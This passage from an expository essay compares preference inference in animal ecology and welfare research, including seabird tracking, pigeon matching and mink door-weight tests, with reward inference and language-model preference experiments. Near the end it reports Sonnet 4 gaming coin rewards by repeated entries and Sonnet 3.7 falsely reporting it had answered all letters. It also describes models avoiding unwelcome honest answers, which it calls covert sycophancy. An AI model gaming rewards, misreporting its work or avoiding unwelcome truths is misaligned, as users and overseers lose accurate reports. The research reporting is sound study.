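| Time-averaged movement model, random wandering | Places reachable at some point in the track | 1.27 |
| Time-averaged movement model, pull towards colony | Area around the colony | 1.28 |
| Step-level movement model, random wandering | Places reachable from the last position | 1.05 |
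| Step-level movement model, pull towards colony | Places reachable from the last position | 1.06 |

The first estimate is 0.41 too high, although its standard error is only 0.008. Ecologists often thin their data, discarding most positions so that the rest are closer to independent. Here thinning roughly tripled the standard error but did not change the estimate. Most of the whole-map models also included distance from the colony as a feature, so a general tendency to stay near home can't explain the overestimate.

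The time-averaged models seem to do better than the first three, but simple counts in grid cells, without a movement model, gave almost the same figure. All three analyses used those counts. Each cell takes the habitat at its centre, so some positions near the edge of a square were probably assigned the wrong habitat, which would lower the estimate. In this run, only the step-level models show a clear benefit from accounting for movement.

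Bouchet and colleagues conclude that commuting can inflate the apparent importance of habitat that animals merely encounter on the way. That is true in the island example, but commuting can't fully explain the 1.41. The simulated birds were also more likely to start foraging in suitable squares. Early in a trip, a searching bird in suitable habitat had about a 12 percent chance each minute of switching to foraging, compared with less than 1 percent elsewhere. Foraging birds move slowly, so they would spend extra time in suitable squares even with the selection coefficient set to zero.

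Short steps would also raise the figure, even without a colony. Suppose an animal with a coefficient of 1.0 wanders at random, and 80 percent of its possible steps end in the habitat where they began. By the formula for long-run occupancy, the logarithm of the ratio of its use of the two habitats would be about 1.6.

The estimate of 1.41 is therefore wrong as a measure of how the birds chose each step, but it may accurately describe where they spent their time. It implies about four positions in suitable squares for every one in unsuitable squares. The step-level models came closest to 1.0 partly because the simulation defined the true value as a weight on the end of each step, the quantity those models estimate.

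The test wasn't entirely circular, though, because the step-level models came within 0.06 despite assuming much simpler movement than the birds' actual mixture of behaviours. Some of that accuracy may be luck, since the version with random wandering used a fixed spread of 1 kilometre a minute in each direction, which is wider than the birds' average step even when commuting. These models needed far more computation, comparing about 97,000 recorded positions with more than three million alternatives.

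An appendix to *Modelling habitat selection using tracking data from central place foraging species* lists what the simulation left out, including wind, memory, other birds, fishing boats and errors in recorded positions. All the simulated birds followed the same rules, and their first direction from the colony did not depend on habitat. A real bird may leave the nest already knowing where it intends to feed. The differences between models would probably be smaller for animals with a weaker attachment to home.

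### Options the person never had

The positions available to a seabird are one kind of choice set, meaning the options an observer assumes the agent was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot assumes the wrong choice set while learning a person's reward function.

In their example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper, has dull packaging and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

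Freedman and colleagues classified errors in the robot's assumed set of options by whether the set was too small, too large, or a mixture, with some real options missing and some false ones added. They also classified them by whether the best option was open to the person. They ignored cases in which the person picks something the robot thought impossible, since the robot would then know that its set was wrong.

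They tested each class in four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. An agent had up to 35 moves to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, with lava in between. The robot knew that the goal was worth 2, but had to infer the reward or penalty for lava and for each extra step. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set, and the robot interpreted it with the softmax rule, once with the correct set and once with the wrong one. Regret is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, and it is negative if the error helped.

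| Was the best route open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some routes missing, some added | 2.06 |

In every class, the median regret was zero, because the wrong set often left the robot's best route unchanged. The mean of 2.06 comes from a few trials with high regret, up to 24.7. With only 24 trials per class, that mean is very imprecise, but it shows that some errors can cause much more regret than others.

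#### When errors cancel

The regrets in the first two rows of the table are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would pick the same route from either of two choice sets. If the person has the first set and the robot assumes the second, the robot's regret is the reward it would have earned using the first set minus what it earns using the second. Swapping the sets reverses the subtraction, which flips the sign of the regret. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

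This doesn't help much when an observer has a consistent bias. If an ecologist always draws the boundary too wide, or a robot designer always forgets that people overlook things, the errors all go in one direction and don't cancel out. The proof also doesn't cover a person whose choice would change with the set of options, as the shopper's would if they noticed the cheaper peanuts.

#### How a robot can learn the opposite

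The worst errors occur when the person is choosing between bad options and the robot thinks good ones were available. Suppose a person gets a reward of −1 for each lava square they cross, and can choose only between a route with six lava squares and one with seven. They will usually take the route with six. The robot, meanwhile, is trying to infer whether the person's reward per lava square is −1 or +1.

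| Routes the robot thinks were open, by lava squares | What the choice of six suggests |
|---|---|
| 6, 7 | 2.7 to 1 that the person dislikes lava |
| 0, 3, 6, 7 | About 110 to 1 that the person likes lava |
| 0, 3, 6 | About 400 to 1 that the person likes lava |

In the last row, the person's choice is the worst in the robot's set, so the robot takes it as strong evidence that the person loves lava. The middle row is almost as misleading, even though it includes every real option. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the robot more certain.

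Freedman and colleagues found this reversal in one of their gridworlds. The person disliked both lava and long journeys, but had only poor routes to choose from. The person's route was longer and crossed more lava than any other route the robot assumed was available, so the robot inferred that the person wanted more of both. When the robot assumed that all of the person's real options were available, as well as some better routes, it correctly inferred the dislike of lava but still inferred that the person liked long journeys.

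An ecologist could make the same mistake when stronger rivals or an unmapped fence keep a deer out of the best habitat. If the deer picks the better of two poor patches and the ecologist treats the whole valley as available, the deer will seem to prefer poor habitat.

In a fifth gridworld, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. This is an ordinary misunderstanding, since people tend to assume that a goal is where a journey should end. The robot treated the goal as just one source of reward among several, so it also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The best route the person considered was long and crossed lava. The robot inferred that the person had deliberately rejected the lava-free route, and its regret was 0.666, a substantial loss from one missing option. This was a single constructed case, so it can't show how common such losses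 are.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers err towards a large assumed choice set, which makes the most damaging class of error less likely. That helps if the person could have chosen the best option. But the error with the peanuts comes from an assumed set that is too large, and an observer often doesn't know which situation applies. The same difficulty arises in Beyer and colleagues' meadow example, where widening the boundary can reverse a selection coefficient.

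### Many routes that are nearly the same

Even if an observer lists every available option correctly, the softmax rule can mispredict choices when many of the options are almost identical. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The rule predicts that a person will go left half the time. If the right side has three nearly identical routes instead of one, the rule gives all four routes equal probability, so the predicted chance of going left falls to 25 percent, although the person's situation has hardly changed.

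The researchers tested this online with 77 participants, after excluding three who failed an attention check. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5 percent of them went left. A second group also saw the two extra routes on the right. From the first group's choices, the softmax rule predicted that 23 percent of the second group would go left, but 41 percent did.

The researchers' alternative, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), predicted 47.5 percent, and the result did not differ significantly from that. But the second group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 57 percent. Extra routes might still have some effect, though less than the softmax rule predicts.

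LESS divides each route's weight by the density of similar routes:

*P*(route) ∝ exp(reward) / density of similar routes

A route's density is the sum of its similarities to every available route, including itself. The similarity between two routes falls along a bell-shaped curve as their features differ more. In the example, the left route has a density of 1 and each right route has a density of 3. With equal rewards, the left route has a weight of 1 and the three right routes have a weight of one third each, so the probability of going left is again 50 percent.

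Ecologists face the same question about area. A selection function treats every hectare as a separate option, so doubling the area of meadow doubles its total weight. Under LESS, a thousand near-identical hectares of meadow would count as roughly one option. The animal's predicted use of meadow would then hardly depend on how much there was, as with the animal that needs one hour a day at the waterside.

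In the example of the deer walking to water, adding nine more routes that crossed no meadow raised the deer's inferred meadow weight from 0.64 to 1.64. If LESS grouped the ten routes that crossed no meadow as one option and kept the others separate, the weight would stay at 0.64. That grouping is right if the deer treats the ten routes as interchangeable, but the analyst can't tell this from a list of routes. The analyst also has to decide which features make routes similar.

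#### Testing the correction

Bobu and colleagues then simulated people whose true objective they knew. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations with LESS and another 1,200 with the softmax rule, covering eight objectives, and analysed each set with both models. The model that had generated the demonstrations recovered the objective better than the other model did. The simulation therefore shows that choosing the right model matters, but only the study with real participants provides evidence about which model people follow.

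The two models differ in how much each demonstration influences the inferred objective. Under the softmax rule, a demonstrated route that resembles many others gets a low probability and has little influence, while a route with few near neighbours has much more. In one simulation, two demonstrations from a crowded region therefore had almost no effect, and the softmax rule assigned high confidence to the objective that the other demonstrations suggested. That objective happened to be correct, but the same process could have favoured a wrong one.

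In another test, the simulated people judged similarity partly by a route's average position, which did not affect its reward, and the observer did not know about this feature. LESS still recovered the objective better than the softmax rule, although LESS itself had again generated the demonstrations.

In a final experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Depending on the task, they had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. The arm could take infinitely many paths, so the researchers had to compare each demonstration with a sample of alternatives, much as an ecologist draws random points from a map. They repeated the analysis with ten different samples to see whether the inferred preferences changed.

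For the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the softmax rule with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the difference disappeared with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the softmax rule was more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparsely populated regions dominated the softmax result each time. Since nobody knew the participants' true preferences, the experiment could measure only how consistent each method was, not whether it was right.

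### Inferring preferences from a single snapshot

Shah and colleagues proposed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that a robot could learn about people's preferences without watching them act, from the state in which it finds their surroundings. As Freedman and colleagues describe the method, the robot assumes that a person has already acted there for a certain number of steps. It treats the current state as the person's choice from all the states they could have produced in that time, and considers the sequences of actions that could have led to it.

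Suppose a robot finds an undamaged flowerbed on the direct line between a door and a gate. Someone who doesn't care about the flowers would walk through the bed on half of their crossings, and someone who cares would walk through it on 5 percent. After ten crossings, the chance that the bed is still intact is 0.1 percent if the person doesn't care and 60 percent if they do, so an intact bed favours the hypothesis that the person cares by about 600 to 1. After a single crossing, the ratio is only 1.9 to 1.

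The snapshot doesn't show how many crossings there were, so the robot has to assume a number. If it assumes ten when there was only one, it will be far too confident that the person cares about flowers. And if the bed was protected by a low fence that is now gone, even ten crossings would be no evidence of the person's preferences.

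## Choice experiments with captive animals

An experimenter working with captive animals can make two compartments equally easy to enter, which an ecologist in the field can't do, and then make one of them harder to enter. Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, treat the direction of a preference and its strength as separate research questions. For example, an animal may prefer straw to sawdust but hardly care about either.

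### Where time works well as a measure

The best evidence for time as a measure of preference comes from pigeons. In *Choice as Time Allocation* (1969), Baum and Rachlin let pigeons stand on either side of a chamber. Each side supplied food on its own variable-interval schedule, in which a timer makes food available at irregular intervals with a fixed average. Once food became available on one side, it stayed available until the pigeon came for it.

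Richard Herrnstein had already found that when pigeons peck at two keys, each key's share of the pecks is close to its share of the food. This is the matching law. For time, it is

*T*₁/(*T*₁ + *T*₂) = *R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₂)

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the times spent on the two sides and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at which the animal gets food there. If food becomes available every 20 seconds on the left and every 60 seconds on the right, a pigeon that switches often will get about three quarters of its food on the left. The law predicts that it will also spend three quarters of its time there.

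Baum and Rachlin found that the ratio of the times pigeons spent on the two sides was proportional to the ratio of the food rates there, but every pigeon spent more time on the right than the food rates alone would predict. They proposed that the ratio of times spent in two activities equals the ratio of the activities' values, where value combines the rate, amount and other properties of the reward. If this were true everywhere, an observer could infer an animal's preferences from how it divides its time.

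Later work allows for departures from strict matching with two extra parameters:

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *b* (*R*₁/*R*₂)^*a*

The bias, *b*, measures any attraction to one side that the food doesn't explain. The sensitivity, *a*, measures how strongly the animal responds to a difference in food. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical sensitivity of about 0.8 for nonhuman animals and says the equation usually explains at least 90 percent of the variation in their choices. A sensitivity below 1 is called undermatching, which *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* describes as a common finding in most studies. If one side yields four times as much food and there is no bias, an animal with a sensitivity of 0.8 spends 75 percent of its time there, instead of the 80 percent that strict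 matching predicts.

Sensitivity also depends on how hard it is to switch. If a pigeon sometimes gets food immediately after switching sides, the food rewards the switching itself, and the pigeon tends to alternate and split its time too evenly. Experimenters therefore usually add a changeover delay, a second or more after each switch during which no food arrives. Longer delays make animals switch less and can make them spend more of their time on the richer side.

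In *Choice, Changeover, and Travel* (1982), Baum made the experiment more like foraging by requiring pigeons to travel a short distance between keys. As the trip became more demanding, they switched less often and favoured the richer key more strongly, eventually well beyond what matching predicts. With a sensitivity of 1.5, for example, a pigeon would spend 89 percent of its time on a side with four times the food. An observer who assumed strict matching would conclude that this side had eight times the food.

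How a pigeon divides its time also depends on the feeding schedule. With timers, the longer the pigeon stays away from the poorer key, the more likely food is to be waiting there, so it gets more food by visiting occasionally. When every peck has a fixed chance of producing food, the pigeon does best by staying with the better key, and pigeons mostly do. Its time shifts from a 3 to 1 split to nearly all on one key, even though the grain is the same and the pigeon presumably likes it just as much.

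Even in an experimental chamber, the time an animal spends on an option depends on both what it gets and what it has to give up. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* uses a model in which the ratio of the two determines the share of time a rat spends working for electrical brain stimulation. In that model, doubling both would leave the share unchanged, so an experimenter can separate their effects only by changing them independently.

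### When animals pay to get in

In *Reorganising behaviour in laboratory mice with varying cost of access to resources*, Sherwin and Nicol (1996) made mice cross shallow water to reach food, shelter, another mouse, extra space, a running wheel, deep sawdust or a set of small objects. When the crossing was longer, the mice made fewer visits but stayed longer each time, so the total time they spent with a resource changed little.

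A mouse faced with a longer crossing might replace twelve 10-minute visits with four 30-minute visits, which still total two hours. An observer who recorded only total time would conclude that the longer crossing made no difference, while one who counted only visits would conclude that the mouse had lost two thirds of its interest. Both conclusions would be misleading, because the mouse has to make the crossing for each visit, however long it stays. Charnov's marginal value theorem also predicts longer visits after longer trips. Hens that have to squeeze through a narrow gap to reach a nest similarly make fewer visits, with little change in total time.

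An animal may spend time in a compartment without using the resource being tested there. In *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, mice had to poke their noses into a sensor to get a drink inside a test cage, and the number of pokes required rose from day to day. The time they spent in the cage did not visibly change as the requirement rose. They also spent more time there when the only drink was water than when they could choose between water and almond milk. The mice could enter the cage without poking the sensor, so the time they spent there was weak evidence of their demand for the drinks.

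In *Broiler Chicks’ Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling*, Monckton, van Staaveren and Harlander-Matauschek (2020) gave 40 young broiler chickens a home compartment and a second one that held feed or one of four kinds of wood shavings, two of them soiled. When the door to the second compartment was open, the chicks spent equal amounts of time there whatever it contained. The researchers then weighted the door to 10, 20 or 30 percent of a typical chick's body weight. The chicks pushed heavier doors for feed, with the heaviest averaging 30 percent of body weight, compared with 22 or 23 percent for the different shavings.

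Thirty percent was also the heaviest door tested, so the chicks might have pushed a heavier one for feed. As the door got heavier, they spent less time with the shavings but more time with the feed, perhaps because a chick that left would have to push the door again to return. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the home compartment always had shavings but had no feed on days when feed was behind the door.

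### Demand curves and maximum price

Marian Dawkins, a biologist who studies animal welfare, argued in the 1980s for measuring how hard animals will work for something. A simple choice test ranks the options but can't show whether the animal would suffer without the one it prefers. Dawkins proposed borrowing from consumer economics, reasoning that an animal is likely to suffer if it can't get something it would work hard for. Food can serve as a yardstick because animals certainly need it.

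A demand curve plots how much of something an animal consumes at each price, such as the number of lever presses per visit. Elasticity is how fast consumption falls as the price rises:

elasticity = −(change in log consumption)/(change in log price)

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the work an animal must do to get a resource halves its consumption. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains that a resource is usually considered a necessity if consumption falls only a little as the work increases, and a luxury if it falls a lot. Some researchers put the dividing line at an elasticity of 1.

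Suppose a rat can press a lever to visit a nest or a tunnel, and the experimenter ends each visit after 10 minutes.

| Presses per visit | Visits to nest | Visits to tunnel | Presses spent on nest | Presses spent on tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 64 | 16 |

When a visit requires the least work, the rat spends 160 minutes a day in the nest and 160 in the tunnel, so an observer would call them equally attractive. But each time the work required per visit quadruples, visits to the nest halve and visits to the tunnel fall by three quarters, so the elasticity of demand is 0.5 for the nest and 1 for the tunnel. When a visit requires the most work, the rat does four times as much total work for the nest as for the tunnel.

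The calculation depends on the 10-minute limit. Without it, the rat could replace sixteen 10-minute visits to the nest with four 40-minute visits, and the elasticity would be 0.5 if measured by visits but zero if measured by time. But 10 minutes may be long enough for a meal and too short for a sleep. In one experiment with pigs, visits to a companion fell faster than visits to food when the researchers kept visits short. Critics replied that a brief visit to a companion might be worth very little to a pig, even if companionship is worth a lot.

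Sherwin and Nicol (1997), in *Behavioural demand functions of caged laboratory mice for additional space*, measured a demand slope of −0.347 for access to extra space. On the usual logarithmic scales, this means that doubling the work reduced access by only 21 percent. They concluded that space was highly important to the mice, but the mice responded similarly to very different amounts of it. Sherwin and Nicol acknowledge that the mice may have been trying to escape the home cage, or searching for something that wasn't there.

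Elasticity also leaves out how much work the animal does in total. If the rat made 160, 80 and 40 visits to a third compartment for the same three amounts of work per visit, its elasticity would be 0.5, the same as for the nest, but it would be doing ten times as much work. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003) make this criticism in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand* and examine consumer surplus as an alternative, which is the difference between the work the animal would have done and the work it did. If a rat would give 60 presses for its first visit of the day, 30 for its second and 10 for its third, and each visit takes 10, its surplus is 50 + 20 + 0, or 70 presses. Dawkins objected that such a measure can favour things animals use a lot when they are easy to reach over things they need only briefly, as with the animal that needs one hour a day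 at the waterside.

Maximum price paid, or reservation price, is a simpler measure. The experimenter increases the work required for access until the animal stops coming. Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, favour it because fewer, longer visits distort it less. It doesn't measure how much of something an animal wants, but it suits things that don't divide neatly into units, such as a nest.

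In inverse reinforcement learning terms, choices made at a single level of required effort reveal only a compartment's net attraction, which is its reward minus the effort of getting in. Choices at several known levels show how much extra effort cancels that attraction, which puts different resources on a common scale. They don't reveal deterrents that are present even when no effort is required, such as a fear of going through the door.

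### What mink paid to swim

Farmed mink live in wire cages, though in the wild the species hunts both on land and in water. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, tested what such animals would pay for things their cages lack. They housed eight males and eight females individually, each in an ordinary farm cage that opened onto seven other compartments:

- a pool 1.5 metres long and 20 centimetres deep
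- a raised platform
- novel objects such as traffic cones, which changed daily
- a second nest made of hay
- toys such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing, to measure the appeal of extra space

The researchers weighted the entrance doors with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for seven days. The heaviest weight was more than an average female mink weighs. Food and drinking water stayed in the home cage, so a mink could live there without pushing through any of the doors.

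The pool ranked first on all four measures of value. Mink spent the most total effort on it and pushed the heaviest doors to reach it, and it had the largest consumer surplus and the least elastic demand. Time was much less informative. As the doors got heavier, visits to every compartment became rarer but longer, and total time with the pool, the hay nest and the novel objects did not change. Video of some of the mink showed that they also spent more of each visit using what was there, so an unchanged total could hide an increase in use.

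In the first experiment, most of the mink could still open the heaviest door for several of the resources, so the maximum door weights they would push to reach the pool, platform, hay nest and novel objects were too close to separate. A second experiment, with another 16 mink, therefore used doors of up to 3 kilograms and moved the food into its own compartment.

| Resource | Average maximum price (kg) |
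|---|---|
| Food | 2.06 |
| Pool | 2.00 |
| View of neighbouring mink | 1.69 |
| Novel objects | 1.63 |
| Bowl of water | 1.59 |
| Tunnel | 1.31 |
| Toys | 1.28 |

The maximum effort mink would make to reach the pool did not differ significantly from the maximum they would make to reach food. They would work little for the water bowl, which suggests that they wanted the pool for more than a drink. How much the mink used a resource when access was free was unrelated to the maximum effort they would make to reach it.

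Mink with free access to water spend very little time swimming. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviews one study in which young mink were in or around the bath in only 1.4 percent of observations, and another that found the same figure for adults. In the study of adults, 14 of 40 mink never went in. The animals and baths differed from those in the door experiments, so the comparison is rough. But ranking resources by time spent would put the bath near the bottom.

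Reducing the mink's time gave a similar result. When researchers cut access to the compartments from 24 hours a day to 2, the mink most reduced their use of the things they had used most, such as the extra nest for sleeping. Economists would say these had the highest income elasticity, with time as the income.

#### Was the blocked pool stressful?

Mason and colleagues also blocked access to four compartments or resources, one at a time, for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 50 percent without food and by 34 percent without the pool. It did not rise when they blocked the hay nest or the empty compartment. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the doors or on any theory of demand.

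Their conclusion that the responses to losing food and losing the pool were indistinguishable is too strong. Their manuscript gives a *t* statistic of 2.47 for the difference, which would normally be significant with 14 animals, so either the number is a misprint or the conclusion is wrong. Even a non-significant difference in such a small sample would not show that the responses were equal.

Vinke and colleagues also suggest that a mink may find it stressful to meet a locked door that used to open, whatever is behind it, and that cortisol might rise because mink like to drink from the bath and drink less without it. The mink did not respond to the locked nest or the locked empty compartment, which counts against the first explanation, at least for the 2001 experiment. A later study by Warburton and Mason found no significant cortisol response, although the mink scrabbled to get in. Korhonen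 and colleagues found a rise that peaked in the second week and then declined.

The review concludes that swimming is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation rather than an innate need, so mink miss it only once they have tried it. In most of the studies it covers, mink with a bath showed as much stereotypic behaviour, such as repetitive pacing, as mink without one. It also describes experiments in which demand for a running wheel was about as inelastic as demand for swimming water. The fur industry helped fund the studies, and Cooper, who worked on the original experiments, co-wrote the review.

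Both accounts can be right. The effort a mink makes to reach a pool it knows about measures how much it values swimming, but we can't infer from it whether a mink that has never seen a pool misses having one.

### What a price can hide

An animal that works to reach something may be responding to its immediate effects rather than its long-term value. Monckton and colleagues found that chicks pushed as hard for soiled shavings as for clean ones, although badly managed litter can cause skin, eye and respiratory disease. The chicks may not have noticed the difference, or they may have liked both for scratching and foraging. They could not have learned within a day that dirty litter might make them ill weeks later.

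Experience can reverse a choice. In experiments by Dawkins in the 1970s, hens from battery cages at first tended to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but came to choose the run after spending time in it. The first choices may have measured familiarity more than preference. *What do animals want* adds that the strength of a preference changes with age, season and time of day, so a single test may not represent what an animal wants over its life.

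Seeing or smelling a resource can also change how hard an animal will work to reach it. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, note that such cues might increase an animal's motivation, or might reduce it by telling the animal what it would otherwise have to go and check. They tested a few mink with the resources either visible or hidden at the point of choice. Food ranked first in both conditions. Mink worked less for toys when they couldn't see them, but hiding the pool seemed to make little difference. The pool result is relevant to farms, where most mink never see a pool.

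The length of a test session affects how to interpret the effort an animal makes to reach a resource. In an open economy, the animal returns to a well-stocked home cage after, say, an hour, so it can refuse to work and wait. Low effort in a short session may therefore show only that the animal expects to get the resource later without working for it. The mink lived in their test cages around the clock, a closed economy, so they couldn't get a pool anywhere else.

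The task can also distort the measured preference. In one study, hens learned to peck a key for food but not for litter, which looked like indifference to litter until other researchers managed to train hens to do it. Hens eat by pecking, so they may connect it with food more readily than with a place to scratch and dust-bathe. To compare fairly how hard an animal will work for different rewards, researchers need a task it can learn equally well for each one.

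Even when an animal works hard to reach a place, its effort doesn't show why it goes there. In Sherwin (1996), *Laboratory mice persist in gaining access to resources*, mice could have lived indefinitely in a cage with food, yet kept crossing water to visit every other cage. Sherwin (2007), *The motivation of group-housed laboratory mice to leave an enriched laboratory cage*, made it harder for mice to leave a well-furnished cage for an empty one. The mice left at every level of difficulty tested. They may have been patrolling or gathering information rather than trying to live in the empty cage.

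## Choice experiments with language model agents

Researchers have tested AI agents in much the same way as the caged mink, letting them choose among several compartments and then making them give something up to enter. The agents are language models, programs trained to produce text, and they act in a simulated setting by writing commands, such as one to move to room 2. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) built a virtual hallway with four rooms and let three models made by Anthropic explore it: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

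### Four rooms of letters

Each room held 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters about topics the model favoured, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks such as stating facts, and harsh criticism. To find the favoured topics, the researchers had asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI and creativity.

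The design rules out several explanations other than preference for where an agent goes. Each session began with a tour in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and wrote a short description of each room. It kept these descriptions throughout the session, so it knew its options, unlike the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. Every room was equally easy to reach, and the researchers shuffled the themes among the rooms each time.

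Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, the model explored freely. In the second, after reading four letters, it had to pay from a gift of 200 coins to enter a room: 20 coins for preferred topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In the third, after the first four letters, it earned coins for entering a room: 2 for preferred topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 20 for criticism.

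| Model and condition | Preferred topics | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, entry costs | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Opus 4, entry rewards | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, entry costs | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, entry rewards | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7, free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
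| Sonnet 3.7, entry costs | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Sonnet 3.7, entry rewards | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

These are average letters read per session, calculated from the paper's session-by-session counts. The paper's summary differs slightly for Opus 4 and gives 4.0 letters of criticism under entry costs.

When access was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read at least twice as many letters on their stated favourite topics as on any other theme. Sonnet 3.7 had also named favourites but read about equally from every room. When entry earned coins, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 moved to the room that paid most, while Opus 4 split its reading almost evenly between that room and its preferred one. The averages understate these shifts because most sessions had only about ten letters, and the first four came before any payment.

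Charging for entry led Opus 4 to read more letters of every kind, including preferred ones, but the preferred letters' share of its reading fell from 42 to 36 percent.

### What the entry fee measured

Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price could have pushed the choice of preferred letters towards zero, so a share of a quarter or more still suggests a strong preference. Sonnet 3.7's results count against this argument. It had no detectable preference when access was free, yet its share of preferred letters was 26 percent without fees and 27 percent with them. The simplest explanation is that the fees hardly affected its choices.

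The fee also applied to each entry, not to each letter. A model that paid 20 coins to enter and then read ten preferred letters paid 2 coins per letter, the same as a model that paid 2 coins to read one letter of criticism. In the eight Opus 4 sessions with a recorded final balance, the model spent an average of 46 coins, enough for two entries to the preferred room, and read about six preferred letters. In one of those sessions it read four preferred letters but spent only 2 coins in total, so it never paid to enter the preferred room. Mice made fewer, longer visits when they faced a longer water crossing, and an agent charged for each entry can do the same.

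The coins bought only entry, and most sessions ended with more than half of them unspent. The researchers acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were worth or gave them a reason to save or spend.

### Time, entries and letters

Time would have been a poor measure of preference in this experiment. Opus 4 spent much of its 20 minutes waiting in the hallway or in a room, writing that it needed to pause and absorb what it had read. Ranking places by time might therefore have put an empty hallway near the top. Sonnet 4 typically read for about ten minutes, then stayed in one room and wrote a series of similar diary entries.

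Sonnet 3.7 stopped exploring after five or six minutes in over 95 percent of test runs and reported that it had answered every letter, although it had usually read about ten of the 80. The researchers suspect their own software, which mentioned the number of letters only at the start and kept only the last 100 actions in the model's record. When they added a count of letters read in the current room, the model finished every letter in a room before moving on. When they told it there were 80 letters, it treated the number as an instruction to read them all. They dropped both changes and cut its sessions to ten minutes. An observer who didn't know about the room count could easily have mistaken its effect for a change in preference.

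Counting entries was no better a guide to preference. Sonnet 4 did not understand that one fee let it stay and keep reading, and it sometimes paid to enter its preferred room repeatedly without opening a letter. When entry earned coins, it found that it could collect them by leaving and returning, or by repeating the move command while already inside. It ended one session with 1,162 coins, which takes at least 59 entries at 20 coins each, but read only four letters of criticism. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 1,150 coins and 5.8 letters of criticism per session. By contrast, Opus 4 once wrote that it should resist the temptation to accumulate coins, and mostly stayed in the hallway.

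The number of letters read is the best of the three measures because the model has to engage with the contents, much as the mice had to poke a sensor to get a drink. But reading a letter doesn't show that the model liked it. Opus 4 reported discomfort with the criticism but also described it as a source of insight, and with free access it read about as many critical letters as coding problems. The room the experimenters meant to be unpleasant may not have been purely unpleasant to the model.

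Tagliabue and Dung investigated whether satisfied preferences could serve as a measure of a model's welfare, if it has any. They consider agreement between what a model says and what it does the most promising evidence, but remain uncertain whether they measured welfare. In a second experiment, they gave models a human wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but 204 when asked to put its answers in a code block, which should have made no difference. Tagliabue and Dung also caution that training may predispose models to behave in particular ways, and that their results are not strong evidence that the models have preferences under more demanding definitions.

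### Choosing a task and then doing it

A simpler design removes the rooms, the idling and the coin collecting. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) showed 20 models from ten providers two tasks at a time. Each model named its choice on the first line and then had to do that task.

They analysed most of the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule for two options, and reported the results on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A model picks an option rated *d* points higher than the alternative with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 600-point lead corresponds to 97 percent. Several features of a question had large effects when its other recorded features were held constant.

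| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen over a similar question without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |

Wang and colleagues interpret the second row as covert sycophancy, since the models avoided questions whose honest answer would displease the user. But each model labelled the features itself, and the models disagreed moderately about which questions had them.

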